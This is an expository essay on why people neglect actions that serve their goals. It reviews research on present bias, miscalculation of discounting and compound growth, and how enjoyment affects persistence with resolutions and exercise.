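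Suppose a medical check-up takes 7 units of effort, and each day of delay reduces its later benefit by 1. Again, β is 0.75 and δ is 1. If the naive agent goes today, she faces the effort of 7 now. If she goes tomorrow, the effort and the lost benefit add up to 8, but both are in the future, so they feel like 0.75 × 8 = 6. She decides to go tomorrow. The next day she faces the same comparison and makes the same decision. If the check-up would have brought her a benefit of 30 on the first day, a net gain of 23, then after 23 days of delay none of that gain is left, even though she never decided to go without a check-up.

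The sophisticated agent doesn't assume that she will go tomorrow. Suppose she knows that if she hasn't gone by Thursday, she will go then. On Wednesday, waiting one day feels like a cost of 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is less than the cost of 7 for going immediately, so she would wait. On Tuesday, waiting two days feels like 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so she would also wait. But on Monday, waiting three days feels like 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so she goes on Monday. She never accepts a delay of more than two days, so she loses at most 2.

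In O'Donoghue and Rabin's own example, someone has to give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report. The films showing on those days are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, so the longer he waits, the better the film he misses. With β = 0.5, the naive agent watches the first film because missing the second feels like a loss of only 2.5, compared with 3 for missing the first. He reasons the same way each week and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated agent watches the first film and writes the report on the second Saturday, because he foresees that he would otherwise put it off until the fourth. Someone without present bias would write it on the first Saturday.

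Foresight can do harm when the pleasure comes first. Suppose instead that he has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive agent expects to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday. The sophisticated agent knows he would give in on the third Saturday, so he sees no point in holding out on the second, and therefore none in holding out on the first. He uses the coupon on the worst film. Similarly, someone who is sure she will smoke tomorrow may see little point in resisting today. Foresight can also make people stricter than they need to be. A person who would be best off drinking moderately may give up alcohol altogether because she knows she would end up drinking too much.

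For tasks with an immediate burden, O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that even a tiny bias can do a naive person great harm. Each postponement harms her only a little, but she can postpone any number of times. In the check-up example, an agent with a β of 0.95 would still put it off as long as each day's delay left her worse off by less than about 0.37. Delaying a real check-up by a single day usually makes almost no difference, so very little bias is enough to make her keep putting it off.

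O'Donoghue and Rabin see some truth in the idea that people eventually notice they keep putting things off. But they observe that people often know they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one.

### Snacks and gym contracts

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) looked for reversals in what people actually ate. They went to workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, a hospital and shops, and offered employees a free snack to be delivered in a week. People could choose an apple, a banana, crisps, coated nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers bar. A week later the experimenters came back with plenty of every snack, told people they could have whichever they liked, and denied having any record of the first choice.

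Of the 200 people in the study, 99 chose fruit in advance, but only about 34 took fruit when the time came. About 70 of the 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had been choosing at random, or had been bored with their first choice, far more of the 101 should have switched to fruit.

Although both kinds of snack arrived at the same moment, Read and van Leeuwen show with an example that present bias can still cause a reversal. Suppose fruit brings 25 in pleasure now and 200 in benefits later, while a chocolate bar brings 100 now and 100 later. With β = 0.5, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 at the moment of eating, and chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150. A week earlier, all of these benefits are in the future, so β halves them all, and fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100.

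Hunger could also explain why people switched, so the experimenters made some of their offers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people were hungry. Hunger did affect choices. Among people who were to receive their snack after lunch, 74 percent chose fruit if they made the advance choice after lunch, but only 56 percent did if they made it when hungry. But people also switched when they were equally hungry on both occasions. Of the 37 who chose fruit in advance after lunch and then chose again after lunch, 62 percent changed to an unhealthy snack, even though they could have predicted what they would want from what they wanted already.

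The study is good evidence that people want healthier food for later than for now. It doesn't show how much this harms them, since one chocolate bar does little damage, and it gives no estimate of β.

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied a decision that cost people more. They used about three years of records, including every visit, for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, a member could pay a monthly fee, usually of more than $70, or buy a pass for ten visits at $10 each. The 866 members who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, and so paid about $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss over a whole membership was about $600.

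A sophisticated person might sign such a contract to make herself go more often, since each visit is free once she has paid the monthly fee. But this doesn't explain why members were slow to cancel after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, costing the member $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a visit to the club. Members on monthly contracts were also 17 percent more likely to remain enrolled after a year than members on annual contracts, which expired unless members renewed them.

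Cancelling a contract, like going for a check-up, takes some effort today, and each day of delay brings a small loss. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long different agents would put off cancelling if it saved them a dollar a day. A sophisticated agent with a β of 0.8 would take about five days, and even one with a β of 0.5 would take less than fifteen. A naive agent with a β of 0.7 would take more than sixty days, about as long as real members did. This match depends on the assumption that the effort of cancelling varies little from day to day, because a naive agent will cancel sooner if an unusually easy day comes along.

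DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked 48 gym users at a Californian shopping centre how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, more than twice the 4.17 that members of the New England clubs made. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Sales pressure could explain some of the contracts, but not the optimistic forecasts. A more serious alternative is that people overestimate how efficient they will be. Someone may think she will have more free time next month, and so expect both to exercise more and to cancel promptly if she doesn't. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this would lead to the same behaviour without any problem of self-control. So their study is stronger evidence that people mispredict what they will do than that present bias causes them to.

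### How strong the bias is

Laboratory experiments can measure β more directly. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. After correction for selective reporting, its estimates of β were 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). A future payment therefore loses about 6 percent of its value just because it isn't immediate, while other future rewards lose about a quarter.

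Weak present bias for money is roughly what the theory predicts, because present bias applies to experiences, and people don't experience a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $55 next month over $50 today can still go out for dinner tonight if she has any savings. *Present Bias* therefore argues that choices between dated payments show little about a person's time preferences unless she is short of cash. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found present bias for unpleasant work but not for money. But O'Donoghue and Rabin also admit that many people in money experiments don't choose the payments that would make them richest, and that nobody quite knows why. Choices that fit a hyperbola can even arise in tasks without any delay.

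But people sometimes show present bias for money too. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, tested 697 Chinese high-school students from low-income families and found strong present bias for both money and food. In a working-paper version, the students took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food on the earlier date if they decided on that day rather than in advance. Perhaps students with little money immediately spend what they receive, so a payment is much closer to an experience for them.

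Researchers may also be more likely to report results that show present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all of the experiments, people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. Imai and colleagues found that people were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely and researchers had modestly over-reported the bias. Whether the reward was money or something else explained more of the variation than any other factor, but this effect weakened once they corrected for selective reporting.

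This makes the gap between 0.938 and 0.750 less certain than it looks. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting in the studies of other rewards, and they didn't limit themselves to one experimental method, so their estimate is probably better. But researchers have studied other rewards much less than money. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), only 13 of 81 estimates were for rewards other than money. The corrected estimate for money in that version was 0.87, and it has since moved closer to 1.

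For health, the estimates for rewards other than money matter most. A person can borrow against next month's pay, but she can't borrow next month's energy for today's run, and she tastes a cake when she eats it. So a weak bias for money doesn't mean the bias is weak for health. With a β of 0.938, the woman deciding whether to run would value the later benefit of 8 at about 7.5, and she would go. If her β were 0.75, she would value it at 6 and stay at home.

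Cheung and colleagues found that present bias is stronger for effort than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food and drink, so her β for running could lie between those for money and food. She will run if it is above 0.875. On these figures, present bias better explains why people eat badly than why they exercise too little. But even the weak bias found for money, a β of 0.938, would make her postpone a check-up for ever if she were naive and each day's delay lost her less than about 0.46.

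Studies that compare people provide less support for this view. Urminsky and Zauberman, in *The Health Consequences of Intertemporal Preferences*, review a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which people who discounted money more steeply were more prone to addiction. The link with body weight is much weaker (a correlation of about 0.09), and people who are patient about money are only somewhat more likely to be patient about health (0.23). Steep discounting also isn't the same as present bias, and by itself it isn't neglect. O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves think that differences in how much people smoke depend far more on taste, prices and the friends they had when young than on present bias.

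A better test would measure people's present bias and check whether those with the most are also the ones who plan to exercise and then don't. Urminsky and Zauberman knew of no study that had reported such a test.

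## The view that people misjudge what a means is worth

A woman may skip a run that takes an effort of 7 because she treats its later benefit of 8 as only 6. She might do this because of present bias, or because she misjudges the benefit. On this view, people may weigh the present against the future consistently and still neglect what serves their goals, because they miscalculate or attend to the wrong thing.

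Ignorance isn't neglect, so the mistakes that matter here are those people make with facts they already have. For example, a saver may know the interest rate and the number of years and still badly misjudge the total.

### Discounting without delay

The best evidence comes from *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025). They asked 500 people, recruited online, to value payments delayed by between a week and seven years. Each question was a list of choices between a fixed delayed payment, such as $50 in twelve months, and an earlier payment that fell by $2 with each row. The row at which a person switched from one to the other showed roughly what the delayed payment was worth to her.

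The same people also valued payments that involved no delay. Instead of "$50 in twelve months", the list offered "$50 shrunk twelve times", where each shrinking took away 4 percent of what remained. That payment was worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. The experimenters paid these amounts immediately, so each question had one correct answer however patient the person was, and anyone who gave a different answer stood to lose money.

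People made the same pattern of choices in both tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. The yearly impatience implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, for every twelve steps of shrinking. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to the shrunken payments, they got the correct δ, 0.96, but a β of 0.85 instead of 1. Economists would normally take a β of 0.85 as strong evidence of present bias.

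Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, had already proposed how such a pattern could arise. A person who struggles to work out what a payment is worth gives an answer somewhere between the right one and a default she would have given without thinking. Suppose the payment is $100, her default is $50, and her answer is 70 percent the right value and 30 percent the default:

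| Months of delay, or times shrunk | Correct value | Her answer | Yearly discount her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $82 | 90% |
| 12 | $61 | $58 | 42% |
| 84 | $3 | $17 | 22% |

The correct yearly discount is 39 percent in every row. She looks extremely impatient over one month and very patient over seven years only because her answers don't vary enough.

This error can't explain all neglect. In the last row, she would pay up to $17 for something worth $3 to her, so the error leads her to do too much for benefits that are many years away. It could explain why someone does too little for a benefit that arrives next month, but not why she saves too little for a retirement thirty years away.

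### Doubt and difficulty

If errors cause the pattern, people who make more errors should show more of it. Enke and colleagues compared each person's answers in the two tasks and found a correlation of 0.34, after allowing for differences between questions. That is high for this field, where few things predict how people discount money. Patience can't affect how a person values a payment she will get today, so something else must link her answers in the two tasks, such as difficulty with the arithmetic.

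They also asked another 645 people, after each list of delayed payments, how certain they were that their choices showed what the payment was worth to them. People expressed some doubt about three quarters of their decisions. The yearly impatience implied by their answers was 4.5 times as high over one month as over seven years when they had doubts, but only twice as high when they had none. People who were sure therefore came fairly close to discounting at a constant rate, though the estimated β was still 0.87, compared with 0.72 when they had doubts. A further 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for only seven days, and doubt was associated with the same pattern.

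Making the questions harder made the pattern stronger. For 302 people, the experimenters wrote either the amounts or the dates as sums, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds for each list. People became less sure of their answers and answered less consistently when they saw the same list twice, and their discounting became more hyperbolic. Present bias does not explain why harder arithmetic would have this effect.

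But the experiments did find some present bias. Some of the lists compared a choice between money now and money later with the same choice moved four to six months into the future. The wait between payments was the same in both, so insensitivity to its length shouldn't affect the comparison. People were still about 4 percentage points a year more impatient when they could have the earlier payment at once. In the matching questions about shrunken payments, the difference went the other way. Present bias was also no stronger among people who doubted their answers or who had to work out sums.

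Researchers who estimate β from the shape of the whole discounting curve seem to mix present bias with miscalculation. Enke and colleagues found that the bias was much smaller when they measured it by moving both payments, so some of the present bias others have reported for money is probably miscalculation. It is unknown whether this is also true for food or effort, which matter more for health. Enke and colleagues think it possible, since those choices are no easier to work out, but testing it would take new kinds of experiment.

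### Are people just confused by the experiment?

A sceptic could say that people misvalue shrunken payments only because the question is strange. Critics have raised this objection to a related study about risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) found that people misvalue a guaranteed payment of 10 percent of $25, when it is described in a roundabout way, much as they misvalue a 10 percent chance of $25. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of the subjects had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The typical subject among the remaining quarter valued the guaranteed payment correctly and misvalued only the gamble.

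The research blog Data Colada explains that someone who answers carelessly tends to choose a value near the middle of the scale, and so overvalues things worth little and undervalues things worth a lot. Oprea (2025) responds in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that even the subjects who made no mistakes show the pattern on average, though not at the median.

This dispute is about gambles, but careless people's answers would also fall in the middle of a list of shrunken or delayed payments. The objection therefore doesn't support reading hyperbolic answers as a preference. It does weaken the case for applying laboratory results to ordinary life, because someone clicking through dozens of lists for a few dollars may take much less care than someone choosing a pension.

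### Growth that people underestimate

Outside the laboratory, the clearest arithmetical mistake is underestimating compound growth. A woman of thirty who is deciding whether to invest $1,000 at 7 percent a year might add $70 for each of forty years and expect to have $3,800 at seventy. She would actually have almost $15,000, because each year's interest also earns interest. If she is patient enough to lock the money away for anything over $8,000, her low estimate will lead her to spend it instead.

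In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) use the term *exponential growth bias* for the habit of treating such growth as a straight line. It affects borrowers as well. If a shop sells a $1,000 sofa for twelve monthly payments of $100, the interest rate is about 35 percent, because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and has the use of little more than half of it on average. She may think the rate is 20 percent, because she pays $200 extra. Stango and Zinman found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. They were also more likely to use financial advice, and gained more from it.

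These are correlations, and people who are bad at estimating interest may differ in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. But the explanation is more convincing because Stango and Zinman's model correctly predicted that the biased households wouldn't have more long-term debt relative to their income, as Levy and Tasoff (2015) point out in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*.

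The mistake doesn't always lead to neglect. If the woman of thirty is determined to have $15,000 at seventy, and expects each $1,000 to grow only to $3,800, she will save nearly $4,000 when $1,000 would be enough. Underestimating growth makes saving seem less rewarding, but it also makes a fixed target seem to require more saving.

People could guard against the error by using a calculator or asking someone. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were too confident both in their own answers to questions about compound growth and in their ability to get the answers from a spreadsheet. They therefore wanted too little help, which may be why the error persists even though help is easy to get.

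### Acts too small to notice

Many means work only through small effects that add up. A single run or cigarette has almost no effect on a person's health. If someone treats that small effect as zero each time she decides whether to run or smoke, she will make the same small mistake thousands of times.

In *The price of a cigarette*, Jackson, Jarvis and West (2025) tried to measure the small effect of a single act. They estimate from British data that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by about 20 minutes on average, 17 for men and 22 for women. Encyclopedia.pub's *The Price of a Cigarette* gives an earlier estimate, from 2000, of 11 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a packet of twenty takes nearly seven hours off a smoker's life, and ten cigarettes a day for a year take off about fifty days. Jackson and colleagues write that most smokers know smoking could shorten their lives, but don't realise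 what each cigarette does.

This average spreads the harm of a lifetime's smoking evenly over every cigarette, so it doesn't mean that skipping one particular cigarette would add 20 minutes to anyone's life. But a smoker deciding about one cigarette at a time needs some figure, and the average is much better than zero. Addiction is also part of why people smoke, and a smoker can know the figure and still light up. Rounding a small effect down to zero probably matters more for means that nobody is addicted to avoiding, such as taking the stairs or putting $5 in a savings account.

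### Deadlines that don't matter

People can also overlook what a task is worth even when they know it. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, argue that a short deadline draws people to a task even when the deadline makes no difference. In one of their five experiments, described by ScienceAlert, 124 people chose between two similar tasks of writing product reviews. The reward was three chocolates for one task and five for the other. Some subjects had no deadline for either task. Others had to finish the three-chocolate task within ten minutes or the five-chocolate task within 24 hours. According to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, 13.3 percent of the first group chose the three-chocolate task, compared with 31.3 percent of the second.

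The short deadline put nobody under real pressure. Government Executive (2018) reports that the task took about three minutes, and that in another version some people preferred a $20 gift card with a short deadline to a $25 one without a short deadline. Present bias doesn't explain this, because people could do either task straight away. The effect was stronger in people who considered themselves busy.

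The chocolate experiment had so few subjects that the difference amounts to about a dozen choices, and most subjects still picked the better-paid task. Doing urgent tasks first may also make some sense. *Sooner Rather Than Later*, a review of why people do things earlier than they need to, suggests that finishing a task spares them the trouble of remembering it. That is a good reason to answer an email before a deadline, but avoiding that trouble is hardly worth $5 when the task takes three minutes.

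Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, later found the opposite mistake in a game where tasks carried both points and deadlines. Players who chose tasks as they went paid too much attention to the points and too little to the deadlines, while those who planned the order in advance did nearly as well as possible. Unlike in Zhu's experiments, players lost something by missing a deadline. But the result suggests that people don't always favour what is urgent, and that planning helps them compare tasks properly.

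If the urgency effect does hold outside the laboratory, it could lead people to neglect means such as exercise, which have no deadline. Someone who always does the most urgent thing next, such as a report due on Friday or a bill due at the end of the month, may never go for a run, even if she would rank it above half of what she did that week.

### Failing to look for a better way

All these errors concern a means a person has already thought of. People may lose more by never looking for a better one. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Salamon (2010) discusses the example of a man whose only goal is to be a great comedian, and who pursues it by watching reruns of a *Garfield* cartoon. Salamon thinks this behaviour can be explained without the hidden motives people often suggest, such as a fear of success. An eight-year-old fails a calculus test because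 most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. Similarly, most ways of pursuing a goal are very ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

Salamon lists what a strategic person would do:

- ask what she is trying to achieve;
- ask how she would know if she had achieved it, and keep track of her progress;
- become curious about anything that would help;
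- find it out, for instance by asking how other people usually reach the same goal;
- try many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and note which work;
- put most of her remaining effort into the best of them;
- check that she really wants the goal, and settle her doubts in advance so that they don't keep draining her energy;
- arrange her surroundings and company so that she keeps going when she is frustrated or tempted.

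People can do all of these things, but they don't do them automatically. Mostly they act from habit or convenience, or remember the goal and do something that feels connected with it, such as watching cartoons when the goal is comedy. A 2026 sequel, *Humans are not automatically strategic — "inner work" edition*, adds the example of someone who wants to get fit and sticks to whatever is most fun and sociable.

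Going through eight steps for a small goal would take more time than it saved, but Salamon chooses examples where the search takes little time. People enter long training programmes to earn more money without spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type for hours every day with two fingers and never try a typing course. If a course took twenty hours and saved half an hour a day, they would make up the time in forty days.

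The essay offers no measurements, and some of its claims are guesses, such as its estimate that perhaps 5 percent of people can understand why these steps would help once someone points them out. It also allows for causes other than ignorance. Salamon observes that a person can know that a glass floor is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Someone can also know that exercise serves her goals, and so judge its worth correctly, without feeling any more drawn to it.

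### Telling error from present bias

Misjudgement and present bias can lead to the same missed run, but only the present-biased woman plans the evening before to go. The woman who misjudges the benefit as 6 compares it with an effort of 7 on both days, so she never plans to run. Misjudgement is therefore a better explanation of why some people don't try than of why others keep breaking their resolutions.

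Information should also affect them differently. Suppose two smokers each enjoy a cigarette as much as 18 minutes of life. One counts the harm of a single cigarette as zero. If she learns that it shortens her life by 20 minutes, she has a reason to refuse it and, addiction aside, she will. The other already knows the figure, but her β of 0.75 means she gives those 20 minutes the weight of 15. Since that is less than 18, she smokes, and telling her the figure again makes no difference.

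If misjudgement is common, then clearer information, simpler choices and good advice should reduce neglect. Enke and Graeber found some support for this. They offered people the chance to revise their choices to follow professional economists' advice, and those who were unsure of their choices were twice as likely to take it. But people who are confidently wrong won't feel they need advice, and Levy and Tasoff's subjects often were. It is also easier to show that complicated wording makes choices worse than to show that plain wording makes them good, since a plainly worded question can still be hard to answer.

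Some neglect remains even when the choice is very simple. The employees in Amsterdam who switched from fruit to chocolate knew what an apple and a Mars bar were, and they had nothing to calculate and no deadline to distract them.

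## The view that wanting an end does not make people want the means

If a woman neglects exercise because of present bias or misjudgement, she gives its later benefit too little weight. On another view, she may weigh the benefit correctly and still not exercise, because judging that something is worth doing doesn't by itself make anyone want to do it.

### Goals without urges

One version of this view separates urges from goals. An *urge* is an immediate emotional pull, such as the wish to sit down after a long walk. A *goal* is something a person aims at when she thinks and plans, such as being fit at sixty. Many goals never produce urges to do what would achieve them. A driver wants her car to start every morning, but booking a service may never be what she most feels like doing.

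If this view is right, neglecting a goal doesn't show that the goal is fake. Someone may put off comparing hospitals for her mother's operation just as long as for her own. But she would run from a tiger, and might even fight one to protect her mother, so she clearly cares about both their lives. Danger creates an urge to act that a table of hospital ratings doesn't. People neglect status too, so the neglect can't be explained by saying that status is what they really want. Plenty of people who would love to be admired never practise speaking in public.

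A sceptic can reply that people plan for status, for example by spending years at medical school, and that many watch their weight and go for check-ups. If goals had so little power to create urges, they would be useless except for impressing others. The sceptic therefore thinks that people who ignore a goal usually hold it less strongly than they claim, as when they approve of wanting to be healthy without actually wanting it.

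This probably fits some people. A man who tells everyone he is going to get fit may want only their approval. But it fits badly with the gym members in New England, who had little reason to pay so much for a goal they didn't really have. Medical school isn't a good counterexample either, because its timetables, exams and classmates mean that nearly every step brings some immediate reward or embarrassment. Someone trying to get fit on her own has none of these.

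The two explanations also imply different remedies. If the later benefit of a run rose from 8 to 10, the present-biased woman, with a β of 0.75, would value it at 7.5. That is more than the effort of 7, so she would go. But if her problem is instead that later benefits give her no urge to run, raising the benefit should make little difference.

### How a means takes on the appeal of its end

In *A theory of goal-systems*, the psychologists Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) give a more detailed theory of how desire passes from an end to a means. They study motivation in the same way as other kinds of thinking, and propose that goals and means form a network of associations, so that thinking of one can bring another to mind. The thought of health might immediately suggest a run to one person but only a vague idea of doctors and vegetables to another.

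Kruglanski, Baldner and Chernikova describe several steps between liking something and acting on it. For a woman who likes the idea of being fit, they are:

- she must like it more than her present state, or she won't desire it;
- she must think she can achieve it, or the desire won't become a goal;
- the goal must be uppermost in her mind at the time;
- she must choose running as the means to it.

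The process can stop at any of these steps. At seven in the evening, she may be thinking about dinner rather than her health. Or she may think about her health and decide to eat a salad instead of going for a run.

Even if she chooses to run, she may not feel like running. *Intrinsic motivation* is the degree to which a person experiences an activity as an end in itself while doing it. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues argue in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (2018) that it arises when an activity and its goal fuse in a person's mind. This is more likely if the two have often occurred together, if the activity is linked to that goal in particular, if the two seem similar, and if the activity achieves the goal quickly.

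Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* compares two walks through a park. Someone strolling for pleasure would find it strange if a friend asked what the stroll was for. If she crosses the same park on her way to work, watching the time and trying not to sweat, the walk is a means. Money is usually a reward separate from the work that earns it, but for a gambler, winning money is part of the excitement of pulling the lever. Pigeons that peck for food become visibly excited while still pecking, as if the pecking had taken on some of the food's appeal.

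Running for health meets these conditions poorly. Its main benefits come years later, no single run produces a noticeable improvement, and sleep and diet also serve health. A cigarette meets them much better, because it relieves a smoker's craving within moments, nearly every time. So the theory can explain why people feel drawn to some means and not to others they consider more valuable. Conflict with another goal may even make a temptation more appealing. According to the idea of *counterfinality*, the more a means harms one goal, the better it seems to serve another, which may be why chocolate tastes so good to someone on a diet.

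### A year of resolutions

In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) asked whether enjoyment or importance better predicts who keeps to a goal. They recruited 2,000 American adults who had made a New Year's resolution. About 40 percent of the resolutions concerned physical health and 17 percent money.

People rated how enjoyable, engaging and positive they found pursuing the resolution, and how useful, important and life-changing it was. On a scale from 1 to 7, importance averaged 6.27 and enjoyment averaged 5.41. They repeated the ratings in April, August and November, and each time reported how well they had kept the resolution.

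The second study followed 267 people in China for a month after the Chinese New Year. Nearly half of their resolutions concerned work or learning. In the third study, 439 people who wanted to walk more copied two weeks of daily step counts from their phones.

The table shows how strongly enjoyment and importance predicted success in each study. A figure of 0.22 for enjoyment means that people whose enjoyment was one standard deviation higher were 0.22 standard deviations more successful, on average. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

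| Study | Measure of success | Enjoyment | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US resolutions, January to April | Own rating | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| US resolutions, April to August | Own rating | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| US resolutions, August to November | Own rating | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Chinese resolutions, one month | Own rating | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Walking, two weeks | Steps per day | 0.34 | −0.09 |

All the figures for enjoyment are statistically significant, and none of those for importance are. Among walkers, one standard deviation more enjoyment was associated with about 1,250 more steps a day, compared with an average of about 6,500. Only 577 of the Americans were still answering in November, and 91 of them had completed their resolution at some point. In January, those 91 had given it an average enjoyment rating of 5.73, compared with 5.18 for the rest, but the two groups had rated its importance almost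 the same (6.23 and 6.18).

Yet when Woolley and colleagues asked another group why they would make a resolution, 90 percent chose its long-term importance over enjoyment. Fishbach puts it more strongly in an interview with Chicago Booth, her business school: "No one sets a resolution because they enjoy doing it." Another 400 people, asked what would keep someone to a healthy diet, slightly favoured importance over enjoyment.

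The idea came from two earlier papers by Woolley and Fishbach. *Teaching temptation bundling to boost exercise* (Kirgios, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment from the 2016 paper, in which high-school students worked longer on hard maths problems if the experimenters encouraged them to enjoy snacks, music and coloured pens as they worked. The 2017 paper reported five studies of resolutions, studying, exercise and eating vegetables. According to Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year's Resolution to stick*, immediate rewards predicted persistence better than delayed ones. But the study of resolutions followed only 96 people, for two months.

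Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach tested whether enjoyment causes people to persist, using Yuka, a phone app that scans the barcodes of food and cosmetics and rates how healthy they are. They described the app to some people as a fun new game and to others as a source of useful and important information. Among the 763 people who scanned anything, the first group scanned an average of 11.6 products over the next 24 hours and the second 9.2, a small effect of 0.21 standard deviations.

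The experiment shows that the description made a difference, but because no group received a neutral one, it doesn't show whether calling the app a game made people keener or calling it important put them off. Scanning a jar for a day also requires much less persistence than running for a year, and people who heard that the app was a game were no more likely to use it even once.

### Novels at the gym

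Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014), in *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*, tried to make exercise itself more attractive. They call their method *temptation bundling*, which means allowing oneself a guilty pleasure only while doing something useful. They recruited 226 people at an American university, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random into three groups:

- one group chose four gripping audiobooks, which they could hear only on an iPod that stayed in a locker at the gym;
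- another had the audiobooks on their own iPods, with advice to listen only while exercising;
- the third received a $25 gift card for a bookshop.

At first, people whose novels were locked up went to the gym an estimated 51 percent more often than those given gift cards. People who had to enforce the rule themselves went an estimated 29 percent more often, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

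The effect shrank week by week and vanished after the gym closed for Thanksgiving. In the seven weeks before the break, people averaged 7.8 visits with locked-up novels, 6.5 with novels on their own iPods and 6.1 with gift cards. In the two weeks after it, the averages were 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7. The order of the groups reversed, which could easily be chance with so few people, but there was no sign of a lasting habit. Even so, 61 percent of those asked at the end of the study were willing to pay at least a dollar to have any iPod they won kept at the gym for a month.

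Milkman and colleagues suggest that people stopped craving the next chapter after some time away from the story. The novels also helped most when people had enjoyed their first workout. Both points fit the idea that people came to the gym for the story rather than for the benefits of exercise.

Kirgios and colleagues later tested the method with members of 24 Hour Fitness, a large American gym chain. Everyone in the four-week programme received reminders and tiny cash rewards. In the randomised part of the study, 2,334 people received a free audiobook, and about half of them also learned about temptation bundling and were encouraged to save their favourite entertainment for the gym. During the programme, the encouraged group were 2.2 percentage points more likely to visit in a given week, which could be due to chance. Over the next ten weeks the difference was 3.2 points, which was statistically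 significant, but the total number of visits did not differ reliably.

Kirgios and colleagues also compared these members with others who had received no audiobook, for a total of 6,792 people. Members with both the book and the encouragement were 10 to 14 percent more likely to go to the gym in a given week, for up to seventeen weeks after the programme. But this comparison wasn't fully randomised. Only about one person in seven downloaded the free book, so the book itself can't have made exercise more enjoyable for most people, although they may have used other programmes or podcasts.

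The trial was part of a much larger one that tested 54 programmes on more than 61,000 gym members. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost* reports that 45 percent of the programmes increased visits, but only 8 percent had a measurable effect after the four weeks. The most successful paid people a small amount to come back after a missed workout. So the effects of attempts to increase exercise usually fade, and enjoyment isn't the only immediate reward that works.

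### Is it just present bias?

People may enjoy a goal because they are succeeding at it, rather than succeed because they enjoy it. In the year-long study, success predicted later enjoyment only weakly (0.043 and 0.037, neither statistically significant). Over the same periods, enjoyment predicted later success about twice as strongly. This favours enjoyment as the cause, though someone may have enjoyed running in January because she was already good at it. The walking study can't show which came first, because people rated their enjoyment after the two weeks of walking.

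Enjoyable resolutions might also just be easier. Woolley and colleagues found that enjoyment still predicted completion, though somewhat less strongly, after they controlled for ease and for how long people expected to keep going. The link in the year-long study came mostly from differences between people, so it is weaker evidence that someone who learns to enjoy her goal will become better at keeping it.

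The results for importance are harder to interpret, since nearly everyone in these studies had chosen the goal because it mattered to them. Height probably predicts little about who scores most on a professional basketball team, but only because short people rarely get onto the team. In the same way, importance may determine who makes a resolution but predict little about who keeps it.

Woolley and colleagues have two answers to this. In the Chinese sample, enjoyment still predicted success better than importance did after they adjusted the two ratings to vary equally. And across 20 popular resolutions, importance predicted which ones people would choose much better than enjoyment did, even though importance varied less. But the studies left out people who thought exercise unimportant and never resolved to do it, and no adjustment can correct for that. In China, people's answers to the three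 questions about importance also didn't match well, and a poor measure of importance would predict little even if importance mattered a great deal. So the studies don't show that caring about an end is useless for pursuing it.

The most serious objection is that a present-biased person would also respond to enjoyment. Suppose an audiobook adds 2 in immediate pleasure to the run that takes an effort of 7. The run's net effort is now 5 and its later benefit still feels like 6, so the woman goes. Milkman and colleagues explain temptation bundling this way, and Woolley and colleagues themselves say that enjoyment matters because people discount delayed benefits.

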